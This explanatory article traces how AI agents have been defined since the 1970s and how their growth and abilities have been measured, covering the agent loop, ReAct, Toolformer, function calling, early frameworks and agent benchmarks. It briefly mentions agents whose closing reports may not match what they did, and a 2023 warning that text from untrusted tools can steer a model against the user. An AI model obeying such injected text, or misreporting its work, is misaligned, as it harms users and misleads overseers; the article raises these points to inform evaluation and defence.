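# Agentic AI in the 2020s: how it has been defined and how its growth has been measured

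## What an agent is, and what the word meant before 2022

Most software developers now use "AI agent" to mean a language model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a prompt, it can answer a question, draft a plan or write code, but on its own it can only produce text. In late 2022, developers began connecting these models to search engines, file systems and email accounts and letting them act over many steps. By 2025, the terms "AI agent" and "agentic AI" were used for a product category, a research field and a subject of policy. Companies, universities and governments have since tried to count agents, their users and the work agents do, but they have no shared definition of an agent.

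Computer scientists have used the word "agent" since at least the 1970s, long before today's agent products. Some of their definitions are broad enough to include a thermostat, but the newer sense is narrower.

### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a programmer maintains the code of an online shop, and an automated test has started to fail. The test checks that a 100-dollar order with a 10 per cent discount costs 90 dollars. She asks a coding agent to fix the failing test.

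The model has no direct access to the shop's code. The software around it, which developers call a scaffold or a harness, assembles the text the model receives. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) lists what this text contains in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent: standing instructions, a description of each tool and its inputs, the folders the agent may write to, when it must ask permission, the current folder and, last, the user's request. The system converts the text into tokens, integers that stand for words or pieces of words, and the model produces new tokens one at a time.

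In this case the model's first reply is a tool call, a structured request for other software to carry out. Simplified, it looks like this:

```
{"name": "shell",
 "arguments": {"command": "pytest test_discount.py",
               "workdir": "/home/shop"}}
```

Nothing has run yet. The scaffold reads the request, checks it against the permissions, runs the command and adds the output to the end of the text: expected 90, got 110. It then sends the whole text, now longer, back to the model. The second reply is a call to read the file that computes discounts, where the code adds the discount when it should subtract it. The third reply is an edit to that line. The fourth runs the test again, and the test passes. The fifth has no tool call in it, only a sentence telling the programmer what was wrong, and the scaffold treats that as the signal to stop. This cycle is the agent loop:

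```
context = instructions + tool_descriptions + user_request
repeat:
    reply = model(context)
    context = context + reply
    if reply has no tool call:
        show reply to the user and stop
    result = run(reply.tool_call)    # if permissions allow
    context = context + result
```

Bolin calls everything from the request to the closing message one turn, and notes that a single turn could include hundreds of tool calls. The repair above took one turn, five model calls and four tool calls, so somebody measuring "agent activity" could correctly report one, five or four. The closing message is also weak evidence that the agent did the work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, and judges success by whether the reservation exists in the database.

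The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, which is why the scaffold has to resend the history every time. The history must fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens (input and output together) that the model can handle in one call. It also grows quickly. If the starting text has $p$ tokens and each step adds $k$, then $n$ model calls send a total of

$$np + k\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

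tokens. With illustrative values of 5,000 for $p$ and 1,000 for $k$, the five calls of the bug fix send 35,000 tokens, while a task of a hundred calls sends about 5.45 million. Twenty times as many steps produce more than 150 times as many tokens. Bolin acknowledges this quadratic growth and describes how Codex limits the cost. Each prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the provider can reuse its earlier computation, and the computing work then grows only linearly. Once the text passes a set length, Codex compacts it, replacing the history with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation so far.

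All of this is short-term memory. For long-term memory, the scaffold stores information outside the model, such as a note on the shop's coding conventions, and inserts it into the context of a later session. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open AI models, makes this distinction between the two kinds of memory. It also records a narrower usage in which "scaffold" means the instructions, tool descriptions and memory that shape the model's input, and "harness" means the code that runs the loop. Most product documentation uses "harness" for everything except the model.

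### The model, the agent and the product

People often define an agent as a model plus a harness, a shorthand that Hugging Face repeats. Two agents on the same model can behave very differently because their harnesses differ in tools, memory and rules for when to stop, and putting a better model in the same harness also changes the agent. Anthropic therefore says that an evaluation of "an agent" evaluates the harness and the model together. People still often quote the score as if it measured the model alone.

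Product names make this harder to follow. Bolin explains that "Codex" covers a command-line program, a cloud service and a code editor extension, all of which run on one harness. The word also appears in model names, such as GPT-5.2-Codex. Someone counting agents could reasonably count Codex as one agent, three or more. Some products are closely tied to their maker's own models, while others, such as Hermes Agent, let the user plug in any model, so a count of products gives little idea of how many models are in use, or which ones.

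The word "agent" can also refer to either a design or a running copy of it. A reader commenting on the Hugging Face glossary suggested avoiding the bare word and distinguishing an agent definition, the file that describes how an agent behaves, from an agent instance, a process running from that file. A company with one definition and ten thousand instances could count itself as having one agent or ten thousand. Sub-agents also complicate the count. If the coding agent in the example had passed the search for the faulty line to a second agent with its own model and instructions, the same repair would have involved two agents, and the programmer might never have known.

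### Older definitions, and whether a thermostat meets them

*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) traces the word's use in artificial intelligence to a 1973 paper by Carl Hewitt and two colleagues. They described an "actor", their basic unit of computation, as "an active agent which plays a role on cue according to a script". Use of the word grew quickly in the 1990s, and most of the definitions still cited date from that decade.

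The broadest definition is also the best known. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, applied the word to anything one can regard as using sensors to take in its surroundings and effectors, such as hands or motors, to act on them. A thermostat qualifies because it senses the temperature and switches a heater, and Roli's *Intelligent agents*, a set of teaching slides based on the book, lists thermostats alongside humans and robots. Russell and Norvig even counted a clock, which they called a "degenerate" agent because it perceives nothing. A later edition of the chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, considers a pocket calculator and concedes that calling it an agent hardly helps anyone understand it. The breadth was deliberate, since they offered the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems, not an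 absolute characterization". They did not intend the definition to sort systems into agents and non-agents, and it would be a very poor basis for counting agents.

Russell and Norvig graded agents by how well they act and how much of their behaviour they have learned. They called an agent rational if it takes whatever action it can expect to score best on some performance measure, given what it has perceived and what it knows. They called an agent autonomous if its behaviour depends on its own experience, and contrasted this with the popular sense of the word, which is only that no human has immediate control. A thermostat is autonomous in the popular sense because it runs without anyone touching it, but it has no autonomy by Russell and Norvig's standard because its rule was built in at the factory.

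Russell and Norvig's skeleton of an agent program receives one percept, updates its memory, chooses the best action, records that action in memory and returns it. The coding agent in the bug fix works similarly, with the growing context serving as its memory and the model call choosing the action. But Russell and Norvig left the goal out of their skeleton because an outside judge applies the performance measure, whereas the coding agent's goal is written into its prompt.

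Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a survey of the field, asked for more. Their "weak" notion of agency has four parts:

- autonomy, meaning that the system operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state;
- social ability, meaning that it communicates with other agents, and possibly humans, in some agent language;
- reactivity, meaning that it perceives its environment and responds in good time;
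- pro-activeness, meaning that it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals.

A thermostat has reactivity and modest autonomy. It has no social ability and probably no pro-activeness, though one could argue that holding a room at 20 degrees is a goal. Wooldridge, one of the two authors, drew the line elsewhere four years later in *Intelligent Agents*, a 1999 textbook chapter. He defined an agent as a computer system that is situated in some environment and can act autonomously there to meet its design objectives. He gave the thermostat as a "simple (and overused)" example, along with a small program that watches a mailbox and changes an icon when mail arrives. An *intelligent* agent also needed reactivity, pro-activeness and social ability, so the thermostat did not qualify as one.

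The "strong" notion of Wooldridge and Jennings keeps the weak properties and adds mental terms (knowledge, belief, intention, obligation). Such terms can be applied to almost anything. They quote the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who said that one can coherently describe a light switch as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. Shoham objected that this description "does not buy us anything", because we already have a simpler account of how the switch works. Wooldridge and Jennings therefore reserve the term "agent" for systems whose simplest consistent description needs mental terms. A thermostat does not qualify, because "too cold, heater on" is enough to describe it. The test depends on what the observer knows, so a system could stop being an agent because engineers had come to understand it better.

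In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) asked what distinguishes an agent from any other program, the question that matters most for counting agents. They objected that if an environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, Russell and Norvig's definition makes every program an agent. Their own definition requires a system to be part of an environment, to sense it and act on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, and to act in ways that affect what it senses later. A payroll program fails because its output does not normally change its next input, and because it runs once and then stops until someone calls it again. A spell checker that runs on request fails for the same reasons, but one that watches a person type and corrects mistakes as they happen might pass.

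The thermostat also meets this definition, because Franklin and Graesser count a designer's goals as the system's own agenda. They accepted this result ("Yes, a thermostat") and granted that the class was too large to be useful without further restrictions. Still, their feedback condition remains more useful than the rest of the definition, because it identifies what the loop adds to a language model. In the bug fix, the edit in the third step changes the test result that comes back in the fourth. A model that answers one question and stops has no such feedback, so it is closer to the payroll program.

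Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards, has its own agent. Sutton and Barto, in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, call the learner and decision maker the agent and everything outside it the environment. At each time step $t$ the agent receives a representation of the environment's state $S_t$ and selects an action $A_t$; one step later it receives a reward $R_{t+1}$ and a new state. The interaction produces a sequence

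$$S_0, A_0, R_1, S_1, A_1, R_2, S_2, \ldots$$

and the agent's aim is to maximise the expected return. For a task that ends at step $T$, the simplest form of the return is the sum of the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + R_{t+2} + \cdots + R_T$$

A footnote in the chapter explains that "agent" replaces the engineers' word "controller" because more readers will understand it. A thermostat is a controller, so it can fill the agent's place in the diagram, but an ordinary one does not qualify as an agent because it learns nothing and receives no reward. A thermostat that adjusted its heating schedule to earn a better score for comfort and fuel use would qualify.

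Sutton and Barto also treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, even a robot's own motors and sensors. By that rule, the files and shell in the bug fix belong to the environment, and much of the scaffold probably does too. That leaves something close to the bare model as the agent. Hugging Face derives today's usage from reinforcement learning but notes that the word has since expanded to include everything around the model that lets it act. Two researchers can therefore disagree about where the agent ends in the same coding tool.

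### Complaints about the word in the 1990s

Hewitt, whose 1973 paper was an early use of the word, remarked at a workshop that "what is an agent?" was as embarrassing a question for agent researchers as "what is intelligence?" was for the rest of the field. Wooldridge and Jennings, who report the remark, thought disagreement over the definition might be harmless as long as people were building useful things, but they warned that "agent" could become a "noise" term. By 1999 Wooldridge saw that researchers generally agreed autonomy was central but agreed on little else, and he feared the word would lose its meaning, as "user friendly" had.

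Franklin and Graesser collected ten definitions from researchers and companies. IBM's centered on acting on behalf of a user or another program, and one from researchers at Apple centered on persistence. A definition from a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology centered on dialogue and negotiation, and seemed to share almost nothing with the seven listed before it. The Internet mailing list for software agents declined to give an authoritative definition in its FAQ. Franklin and Graesser suspected that each definition came from the examples its writer had in mind, and said this was certainly true of their own.

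Analysts were forecasting the market for agents before there was an agreed definition of the term. Wooldridge and Jennings cite a prediction by the consultancy Ovum that the agent technology industry would be worth some 3.5 billion US dollars worldwide by 2000. They cite it as a sign that industry was taking agents seriously, immediately before they discuss the lack of a definition.

### Where "agentic" came from

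The adjective "agentic" came to computing from psychology. According to Merriam-Webster, psychologists and sociologists used it, especially from the second half of the twentieth century, to describe behaviour and traits they saw as driven by a desire for mastery, success and power. The dictionary links this sense to the psychologist David Bakan and contrasts it with "communal", which describes behaviour that builds relationships.

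Stanley Milgram, known for his experiments on obedience to authority, used "agentic" in nearly the opposite of its current sense. *The word agent is ambiguous*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes his account of the "agentic state", in which people come to see themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes and no longer feel responsible for what they do. Albert Bandura's usage is closer to the current one. In *Toward a Psychology of Human Agency*, he names forethought, self-reactiveness and self-reflectiveness as people's main agentic properties. He describes forethought as making plans, adopting goals and picturing likely outcomes.

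Botti's main complaint in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) is that the new vocabulary relabels old research. The paper credits Bandura with introducing the term "agentic" in a 1986 book. That cannot be its origin, because Milgram, who died in 1984, had already used it, and Botti also mentions uses in social psychology in the 1970s. Bandura may well have made the word popular.

The noun "agent" already had the two conflicting senses that Milgram and Bandura gave "agentic". An agent can be someone who acts, or someone who acts for another person, as a travel agent does. Franklin and Graesser noticed this split in 1996 and chose to define the first sense, reasoning that nobody can act for another without acting. Nitsuh Abebe, in a *New York Times* column quoted in Languagehat's *Abebe On Language*, calls the double meaning "incredibly handy for the tech industry", since "agentic" can suggest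 a helper even when the speaker is boasting that the system manages without us. The coding agent in the example fits both senses because it works on the programmer's behalf and chooses the steps itself. Botti dates the adjective's adoption in artificial intelligence to the 2020s, when the field had already been arguing about the noun for three decades.

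## Language models get tools, and the first agent frameworks appear, 2022–2023

The agent loop in the bug fix goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a prompting method that researchers at Princeton University and Google published in October 2022. Language models could already reason in text through chain-of-thought prompting, a technique from earlier that year that gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. They could also take some actions. OpenAI's WebGPT had browsed the web in 2021, and Google's SayCan had proposed actions for a robot. *ReAct* combined reasoning and acting in a loop in which the model writes a thought, takes an action, reads the result and writes another thought.

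### ReAct

At step $t$ an agent has a context $c_t$, which holds everything it has observed and done so far, and it picks an action from a set $\mathcal{A}$. ReAct makes a small formal change by adding a second set, $\mathcal{L}$, of anything the model could write in words, so the agent now picks from $\mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$. A thought is any choice $\hat{a}_t$ from $\mathcal{L}$. It changes nothing outside the model and produces no observation, but it is added to the context, $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$, and so can influence later choices.

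The model learns the format from a few worked examples that people wrote by hand and put in the prompt. One of them answers the question of whom Matt Groening named Milhouse, a character in *The Simpsons*, after. Shortened and reworded, it runs:

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I only need to find Milhouse's namesake. | search[Milhouse] | A recurring character in *The Simpsons* |
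| 2 | No namesake here. I could look for "named after". | lookup[named after] | President Richard Nixon, middle name Milhous |
| 3 | That settles it. | finish[Richard Nixon] | (none) |

Here "search" returns the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, "lookup" returns the next sentence that contains a phrase, and "finish" ends the run. Yao and colleagues gave prompts like this to PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, without retraining it. For comparison, they also tested prompts with only the actions or only the thoughts.

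On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need two or more Wikipedia passages, ReAct answered 27.4% correctly, compared with 25.7% for actions alone and 29.4% for reasoning alone. Adding the tool to reasoning therefore lowered accuracy slightly. The best prompting result, 35.1%, came from a hybrid that tried ReAct first and, if it ran out of steps, took a majority vote over 21 samples of reasoning alone. Systems trained for the task reached 67.5%.

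The gains were much larger on tasks that consisted of acting. ALFWorld is a text game of household chores, such as finding an object and examining it under a lamp. With the best of six prompts, ReAct completed 71% of 134 unseen games, compared with 45% for actions alone and 37% for a system trained on 100,000 expert runs per type of chore. Even with the worst prompt, ReAct completed 48%. In a simulated online shop, it bought a fully suitable product 40% of the time, compared with 30% for actions alone and about 60% for human experts.

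Yao and colleagues also read 100 HotpotQA runs each from ReAct and from reasoning alone, half of them successful. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures with reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors. In a frequent pattern among these, the model got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions, a behaviour that Auto-GPT users also encountered six months later.

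Researchers disagree about why ReAct works. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes its performance to the close similarity between the worked examples and the problem to be solved, rather than to the interleaving of thoughts with actions. Even trivial changes to the examples, such as substituting synonyms, could disrupt that performance. This explanation seems plausible for ALFWorld, where the prompts for each type of chore used examples of that type. Later agent loops share ReAct's practice of returning each tool result to the model before its next choice, which the criticism does not challenge. ReAct is now standard background well outside computer science. For example, *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) presents it as a general paradigm to readers interested in 3D printing.

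### Training a model to call tools

ReAct changed the prompt and left the model as it was. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, retrained the model so that it would decide for itself when to call a tool. They used GPT-J, a much smaller open model, and five tools: a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a Wikipedia search and a question-answering system. Labelling thousands of useful calls by hand would have been expensive, so they had the model produce its own training data:

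1. They showed GPT-J a few examples and had it insert possible calls into ordinary web text. If a sentence reports that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test, the model might insert `Calculator(400 / 1400)` just before "29%".
2. They ran every proposed call and recorded the result, here 0.29.
3. They kept a call only if its result made the following words easier to predict.
4. They trained GPT-J further on the text with the surviving calls in it.

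The third step needs no human judgement. Let $L_i^+$ be the model's prediction loss (lower is better) on the words after position $i$ when it has seen the call and its result. Let $L_i^-$ be the smaller of two other losses, one with no call at all and one with the call but no result. A call survives if

$$L_i^- - L_i^+ \geq \tau_f$$

for a chosen threshold $\tau_f$. Only the next five tokens count towards the loss, so a result has to help almost at once. The test is a rough one. A pointless Wikipedia search for "Fast train success" scored 0.92, higher than a useful translation at 0.70. It was also wasteful, since more than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator calls.

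Toolformer solved 40.4% of the problems in ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, while GPT-3, about 25 times its size, solved 14.0%. With tool calls switched off, Toolformer solved 14.8%, so most of the gain came from the calculator. Search helped less. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, Toolformer scored 48.8% and GPT-3 scored 65.9%. Schick and colleagues attributed this partly to their simple search engine and partly to the model's inability to rephrase a query or browse further results.

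Toolformer could not chain tool calls because of how it was designed and trained. Schick and colleagues allowed only one call per input, to stop the model from calling tools endlessly, and they sampled each call separately, so the training text contained no examples of one tool's output feeding another. Toolformer therefore used tools without running an agent loop, since a tool's result could affect the text the model wrote next but not its next action. A count of "models that use tools" from early 2023 would include systems that hardly anyone would now call agents.

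### Function calling

Early ReAct-style scaffolds had to extract the model's action from its free-text reply. A scaffold might search the reply for "Action:" and read the text in the square brackets after it. If the model wrote "Action: I will search for Milhouse", or left out a bracket, the scaffold could not run the action, even though a human reader would have understood it.

OpenAI gave developers a more dependable route on 13 June 2023. In OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), the company announced versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with extra training to recognise when a request needs a function and to reply with structured data. The developer describes each function in JSON Schema, a standard notation for the fields a piece of data must contain. For the announcement's weather example, a description could look like this:

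```
{"name": "get_current_weather",
 "parameters": {
   "type": "object",
   "properties": {
     "location": {"type": "string"},
     "unit": {"type": "string",
              "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}}}}
```

When a user asks about the weather in Boston, the model returns the name of the weather function with "Boston" in the location field. The developer's code looks up the weather and passes the answer back to the model. In a blog note, *OpenAI: Function calling and other API updates*, the programmer Simon Willison called this design effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern.

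Willison recalled in *OpenAI: Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* that the model's replies were usually valid JSON but that nothing guaranteed it. OpenAI later reported in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 matched complex schemas less than 40% of the time, while a model from August 2024 scored 100% with a new mode that constrains its output to the schema. A well-formed call can still name the wrong city or email the wrong person. The 2023 announcement already warned that text returned by an untrusted tool could instruct the model to do things the user did not want, and it advised developers to ask for confirmation before an agent sends an email or buys something.

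### What four early frameworks added

A function call is a single step. The first agent frameworks offered ready-made code for the rest of the scaffold, which developers would otherwise have to write themselves.

LangChain came first, in October 2022. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of the earliest orchestration frameworks, built from modular parts such as models and chains. A chain passes the output of one step to the next. An online shop could use one to summarise a customer's complaint, look up the order and then draft a reply. If the developer has fixed the sequence of steps in advance, the result is a workflow, in which the model never chooses what to do next. LangChain could build agents too, but the original chain design handled loops poorly, so the project added a second framework, LangGraph,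 for them. Because LangChain could build both workflows and agents, its number of users is a poor guide to the number of agents.

Auto-GPT let the model choose the steps. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released it on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4. The user entered a name, a role and up to five goals, and the program broke the goals into sub-tasks and worked through them using web searches and files. The project's page, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, described it as an experiment that would "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set". Unlike LangChain, it was a finished application that a person could run.

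BabyAGI, released within days of Auto-GPT, reduced the idea to a task list that the model writes for itself. The program has the model carry out the first task, add any new tasks the result suggests, and reorder the list by priority. It then repeats these steps with the new first task.

Microsoft's AutoGen, released later in 2023, split the work between several agents that send each other messages. One agent might write the discount fix while another runs the tests and reports what failed. Wang and colleagues summarise this as "conversation as computation". AutoGen is the earliest of the four to fit the narrower definition of "agentic" that some organisations now prefer, which requires a system of several coordinated agents.

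### Why early runs looped, drifted and ran up costs

Auto-GPT received harsh reviews within weeks. Xiao (2023), in *Auto-GPT Unmasked*, judged it unsuitable for real-world applications. Chatterjee, in *You Shouldn't Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why*, reported that it often got stuck in loops and produced nothing over long periods. Will Knight of *Wired* asked it for a public figure's email address, and it did not get the right one.

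Limited memory was probably a major cause of the loops. The standard GPT-4 of the time could handle about 8,000 tokens per call. If a run starts with 1,000 tokens of instructions and goals and each step adds 500, the window is full after 14 steps, and the scaffold then has to leave something out. If it leaves out the record of a failed search, the model may well try that search again. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, also blamed the finite context window for runs that went "off the rails". The window's size cannot be the whole explanation, since ReAct runs repeated themselves within a few steps, while their history was still in the context. Yao and colleagues suspected their decoding method, which always took the most probable next token. If an action fails twice in the same way, the model receives much the same text each time and tends to produce the same reply.

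Drift has a simpler cause. In BabyAGI, the model proposes new tasks based on its previous result, and no one outside the loop checks whether they still serve the original goal. The list can also grow faster than the program works through it. If each finished task adds $m$ new ones, a list that starts with one task has $1 + n(m-1)$ tasks after $n$ steps. With $m = 2$, 21 tasks are waiting after 20 are completed, and many of them are further from the goal than the first task was.

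Users paid as much for an agent's useless steps as for its useful ones. GPT-4 then cost at least 3 cents per 1,000 input tokens and 6 cents per 1,000 output tokens. At those minimum rates, a step that used 7,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens cost 27 cents, so 50 such steps cost $13.50 and an unattended loop of 1,000 cost $270.

### The arithmetic of compounding error

Sceptics often make a more general argument against long runs. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$ and the task needs $n$ steps, all of them correct. Then the chance of finishing is

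$$P = p^n$$

If an agent has a 95% chance of getting each step right, and errors are independent, it has about a 36% chance of completing 20 steps without an error ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$) and about a 0.6% chance of completing 100. People were still making this argument in 2025, when *The Real Limits of AI Agents in 2025*, a post by the software company Serokell, claimed that fully autonomous agents fail "under simple math".

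The multiplication is right, but it rests on two assumptions that often fail. One is that every step carries the same independent risk. If half of all tasks are easy, with no errors, and half are hard, with 90% success per step, the average is still 95% per step, but the agent finishes 56% of its 20-step tasks (all the easy ones and about 12% of the hard ones). Such variation between tasks always raises the figure above 36%, but the success rate within a run may fall as the context fills up, which would push the figure below 36%.

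The other assumption, that no error is ever repaired, matters more. If the agent notices and fixes a share $r$ of its errors before they do damage, the formula becomes

$$P = \bigl(1 - (1-p)(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

If each of 20 steps succeeds with probability $p = 0.95$, fixing half the errors raises the chance of finishing from 36% to 60%, and fixing four in five raises it to 82%. ReAct's worked examples demonstrated this kind of correction. In one, a search for "High Plains" returns a page about two different regions, and the next thought narrows the search to the United States. People can also step in. In one failed ALFWorld run, Yao and colleagues edited just two of the model's thoughts, and the run then succeeded.

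An agent can correct a mistake only if it can tell that something has gone wrong. A coding agent can learn this from a failing test, but nothing flags a plausible false sentence in a market report, and nobody can take back an email once the agent has sent it. In Yao and colleagues' sample, searches that returned nothing useful still accounted for 23% of ReAct's failures, because the model had difficulty recovering from them. So $p^n$, the chance of completing $n$ independent steps that each succeed with probability $p$, is a reasonable first estimate for Auto-GPT in 2023, which had few outside checks, but a poor one for an agent that can test its own work.

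### Which difficulties persisted

Wang and colleagues collected 1,575 agent projects from GitHub and 8,710 discussions in which their developers asked for help or reported faults. They used GPT-4 to summarise each discussion, then sorted the problems into types. Runs that failed to end properly made up 21.63% of the problems. In about 8% of cases, tools or agents kept calling one another until the system hit a limit on the number of steps. Memory was still a weak point, and some frameworks gave fragmented replies once a conversation passed 20 turns. Designs like AutoGen's had a similar loop, in which agents in a shared conversation triggered duplicate replies from one another.

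Tool connections also remained troublesome, even after MCP, a shared standard from late 2024, eased some of the incompatibility. Conflicts between software versions made up 23.53% of the problems, slightly more than runs that would not end, because an agent depends on a model, a framework and many libraries that all change quickly. For instance, AutoGen's move from version 0.2 to 0.4 broke existing code and split its community.

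These percentages are shares of the problems developers wrote about, so they do not measure how often agents fail. They also mix old complaints with new ones, because the projects date from 2022 to July 2025. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Its introduction gives 25.6% for termination problems, which would put them ahead of version conflicts.

### GitHub stars as a measure of growth

In 2023, people usually cited the number of GitHub stars a project had as evidence that agents were quickly becoming popular. Anyone with a GitHub account can star a project by clicking a button, without installing the software or ever returning to the page. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) describes a star as a way to show appreciation or bookmark something.

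Auto-GPT gained stars extraordinarily fast. Changelog Nightly (2023), a daily email about popular projects, listed it with 2,104 stars on 2 April, three days after release, and 35,559 on 12 April, when LangChain had 25,063. On 15 April it had 67,717, according to Tech Garden's *Explore the Most Popular Projects and Stay Up-to-Date on the Latest Releases* (2023). In the same fortnight, reviewers were calling it unfit for real work. The total has since reached roughly 184,000, according to githublb's leaderboard page *AutoGPT*, so the project gained more than a third of its present stars in its first 16 days. Few people remove a star, so the count keeps rising after interest has faded.

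GitHub stars can also be bought. Hao He and colleagues searched GitHub's activity records from July 2019 to December 2024 for accounts that starred a single project and then did almost nothing else, and for groups of at least 50 accounts that starred the same ten or more projects within short periods. They found six million suspected fake stars, under 2% of the total, and 18,617 projects that had probably run a campaign to obtain them. GitHub had since removed about 90% of those projects, compared with 5% of a random sample, which suggests that the method mostly caught real abuse. Most of the projects seem to have been disguised malware. Among the surviving projects that the researchers classified, AI was the second most common subject, at 16.6%, after spam.

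None of this shows that an agent framework bought stars. He and colleagues avoid naming individual projects unless they are plainly malicious, and the practice surged only in 2024, a year after Auto-GPT's rise. Its stars were probably genuine, and even genuine stars mainly record attention. Wang and colleagues set the star counts of ten frameworks beside two signs of use: how many public GitHub projects depend on the framework, and how many of their own 1,575 agent projects carry its name as a topic label. Five of the ten, as of July 2025:

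| Framework | Stars | Dependent projects | Labelled projects in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 119,000 | 272,000 | 105 |
| MetaGPT | 59,200 | 119 | 2 |
| AutoGen | 51,400 | 3,900 | 22 |
| BabyAGI | 21,900 | not public | 3 |
| LangGraph | 20,600 | 33,400 | 26 |

MetaGPT, which imitates a software company staffed by agents, has nearly three times as many stars as LangGraph, but LangGraph has about 280 times as many dependent projects. The paper's text gives lower star counts for both than its table does, but the contrast is just as large.

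Counts of dependent projects are better evidence of use than stars, but they leave out private company code and suit libraries better than applications. Somebody who ran Auto-GPT on a laptop every day would not have added to the count. Adding up the counts for different frameworks would also count many projects more than once. Among the most-starred quarter of the projects that Wang and colleagues studied, 96% used two or more frameworks.

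## The first agent benchmarks and their faults, 2023–2025

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, to measure whether an agent can do its job. GitHub stars and counts of dependent projects don't measure this. An ordinary language-model benchmark scores a model's answers to questions against an answer key. In an agent benchmark, the agent takes many steps in an environment, such as a copy of a website or a folder of code, and the score usually depends on the state of the environment at the end. For the discount bug fix, a benchmark would rerun the failing test and ignore the agent's closing message.

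This kind of check allows for the different routes an agent might take to a goal. It also gives full marks to anything that produces the right end state, including doing nothing if nothing needed to change. Auditors later found this problem in several popular benchmarks.

### WebArena

For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-sharing site and a web content management system, and filled them with data from real sites. Because the copies run on the tester's own machines, changes to live websites cannot affect the results. The benchmark has 812 tasks, written from 241 templates.

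One task is to post a question asking "whether I need a car in NYC". The agent must find a suitable forum, open the form, write the post and submit it. A program then finds the latest post and checks that its address contains "/f/nyc" and its text contains "a car in NYC". If a task asks for information, the program looks for an exact answer or required words, or GPT-4 judges whether the reply means the same as the reference answer. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as finding the phone number of a shop that does not list one, and the agent passes if it recognises that the task cannot be done.

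The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the tasks, while computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of 170. Half of the students' failures came from misreading the request or leaving the job unfinished. A year later, in mid-2024, the leading agent completed 35.8%. That result is too old to indicate what agents can do at the end of 2026.

### GAIA

Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) wrote 466 questions for *GAIA* that were meant to be simple for people but impossible for a language model to answer from memory. They sorted the questions into three levels of difficulty and kept the answers to 300 of them secret. One question from the easiest level is how many people enrolled in a 2018 clinical trial on acne and the bacterium *H. pylori*, according to the website of the US National Institutes of Health. Its writer needed eight steps and eight minutes to find the answer, 90.

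GAIA's scoring program checks for a near-exact match with a single correct answer, as in an ordinary test. GAIA counts as an agent benchmark because the agent should need to browse, open files or run code to find that answer. The program does not check how the agent found it, so a lucky guess would score full marks.

People answered 92% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. The researchers chose GPT-4's plugins by hand for each question, so they called its score an "oracle" estimate of what it could do with better tools. Auto-GPT, which used the same model but chose its own tools, correctly answered 14.4% of the easiest questions, 0.4% of the middle level and none of the hardest, about 5% overall. *Long Term Memory* (October 2024) reported that a system called Omne led on the secret questions with 40.53% and scored 46.06% on the public ones. That leading score,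 like WebArena's 35.8%, is too old to describe current agents.

### SWE-bench

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from the history of 12 popular Python projects. Each task consists of a problem report from GitHub and the project's code from before the problem was fixed. From about 90,000 proposed code changes, they kept the 2,294 that resolved a reported problem, came with tests, and made at least one failing test pass. To score a model, they apply its change to the code and run the tests. The change must pass the tests that the human fix made pass, as well as others (a median of 51) that check whether it has broken anything else.

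One task comes from Sphinx, a program that generates documentation. Sphinx was formatting the heading "Other Parameters" wrongly when a particular setting was on. A model the researchers had trained for such work edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on. The model failed the task because a test turned the setting off.

The best model in the paper's main comparison, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. It resolved 4.8% when the researchers gave it the files that the human fix had changed. They did not measure a human baseline, although a human had solved every task. None of these early systems was an agent, because a search program picked some files and the model wrote one change without running anything. Later systems such as SWE-agent let the model explore the code and use a command line, so the rise in scores since 2023 reflects better scaffolds as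 well as better models.

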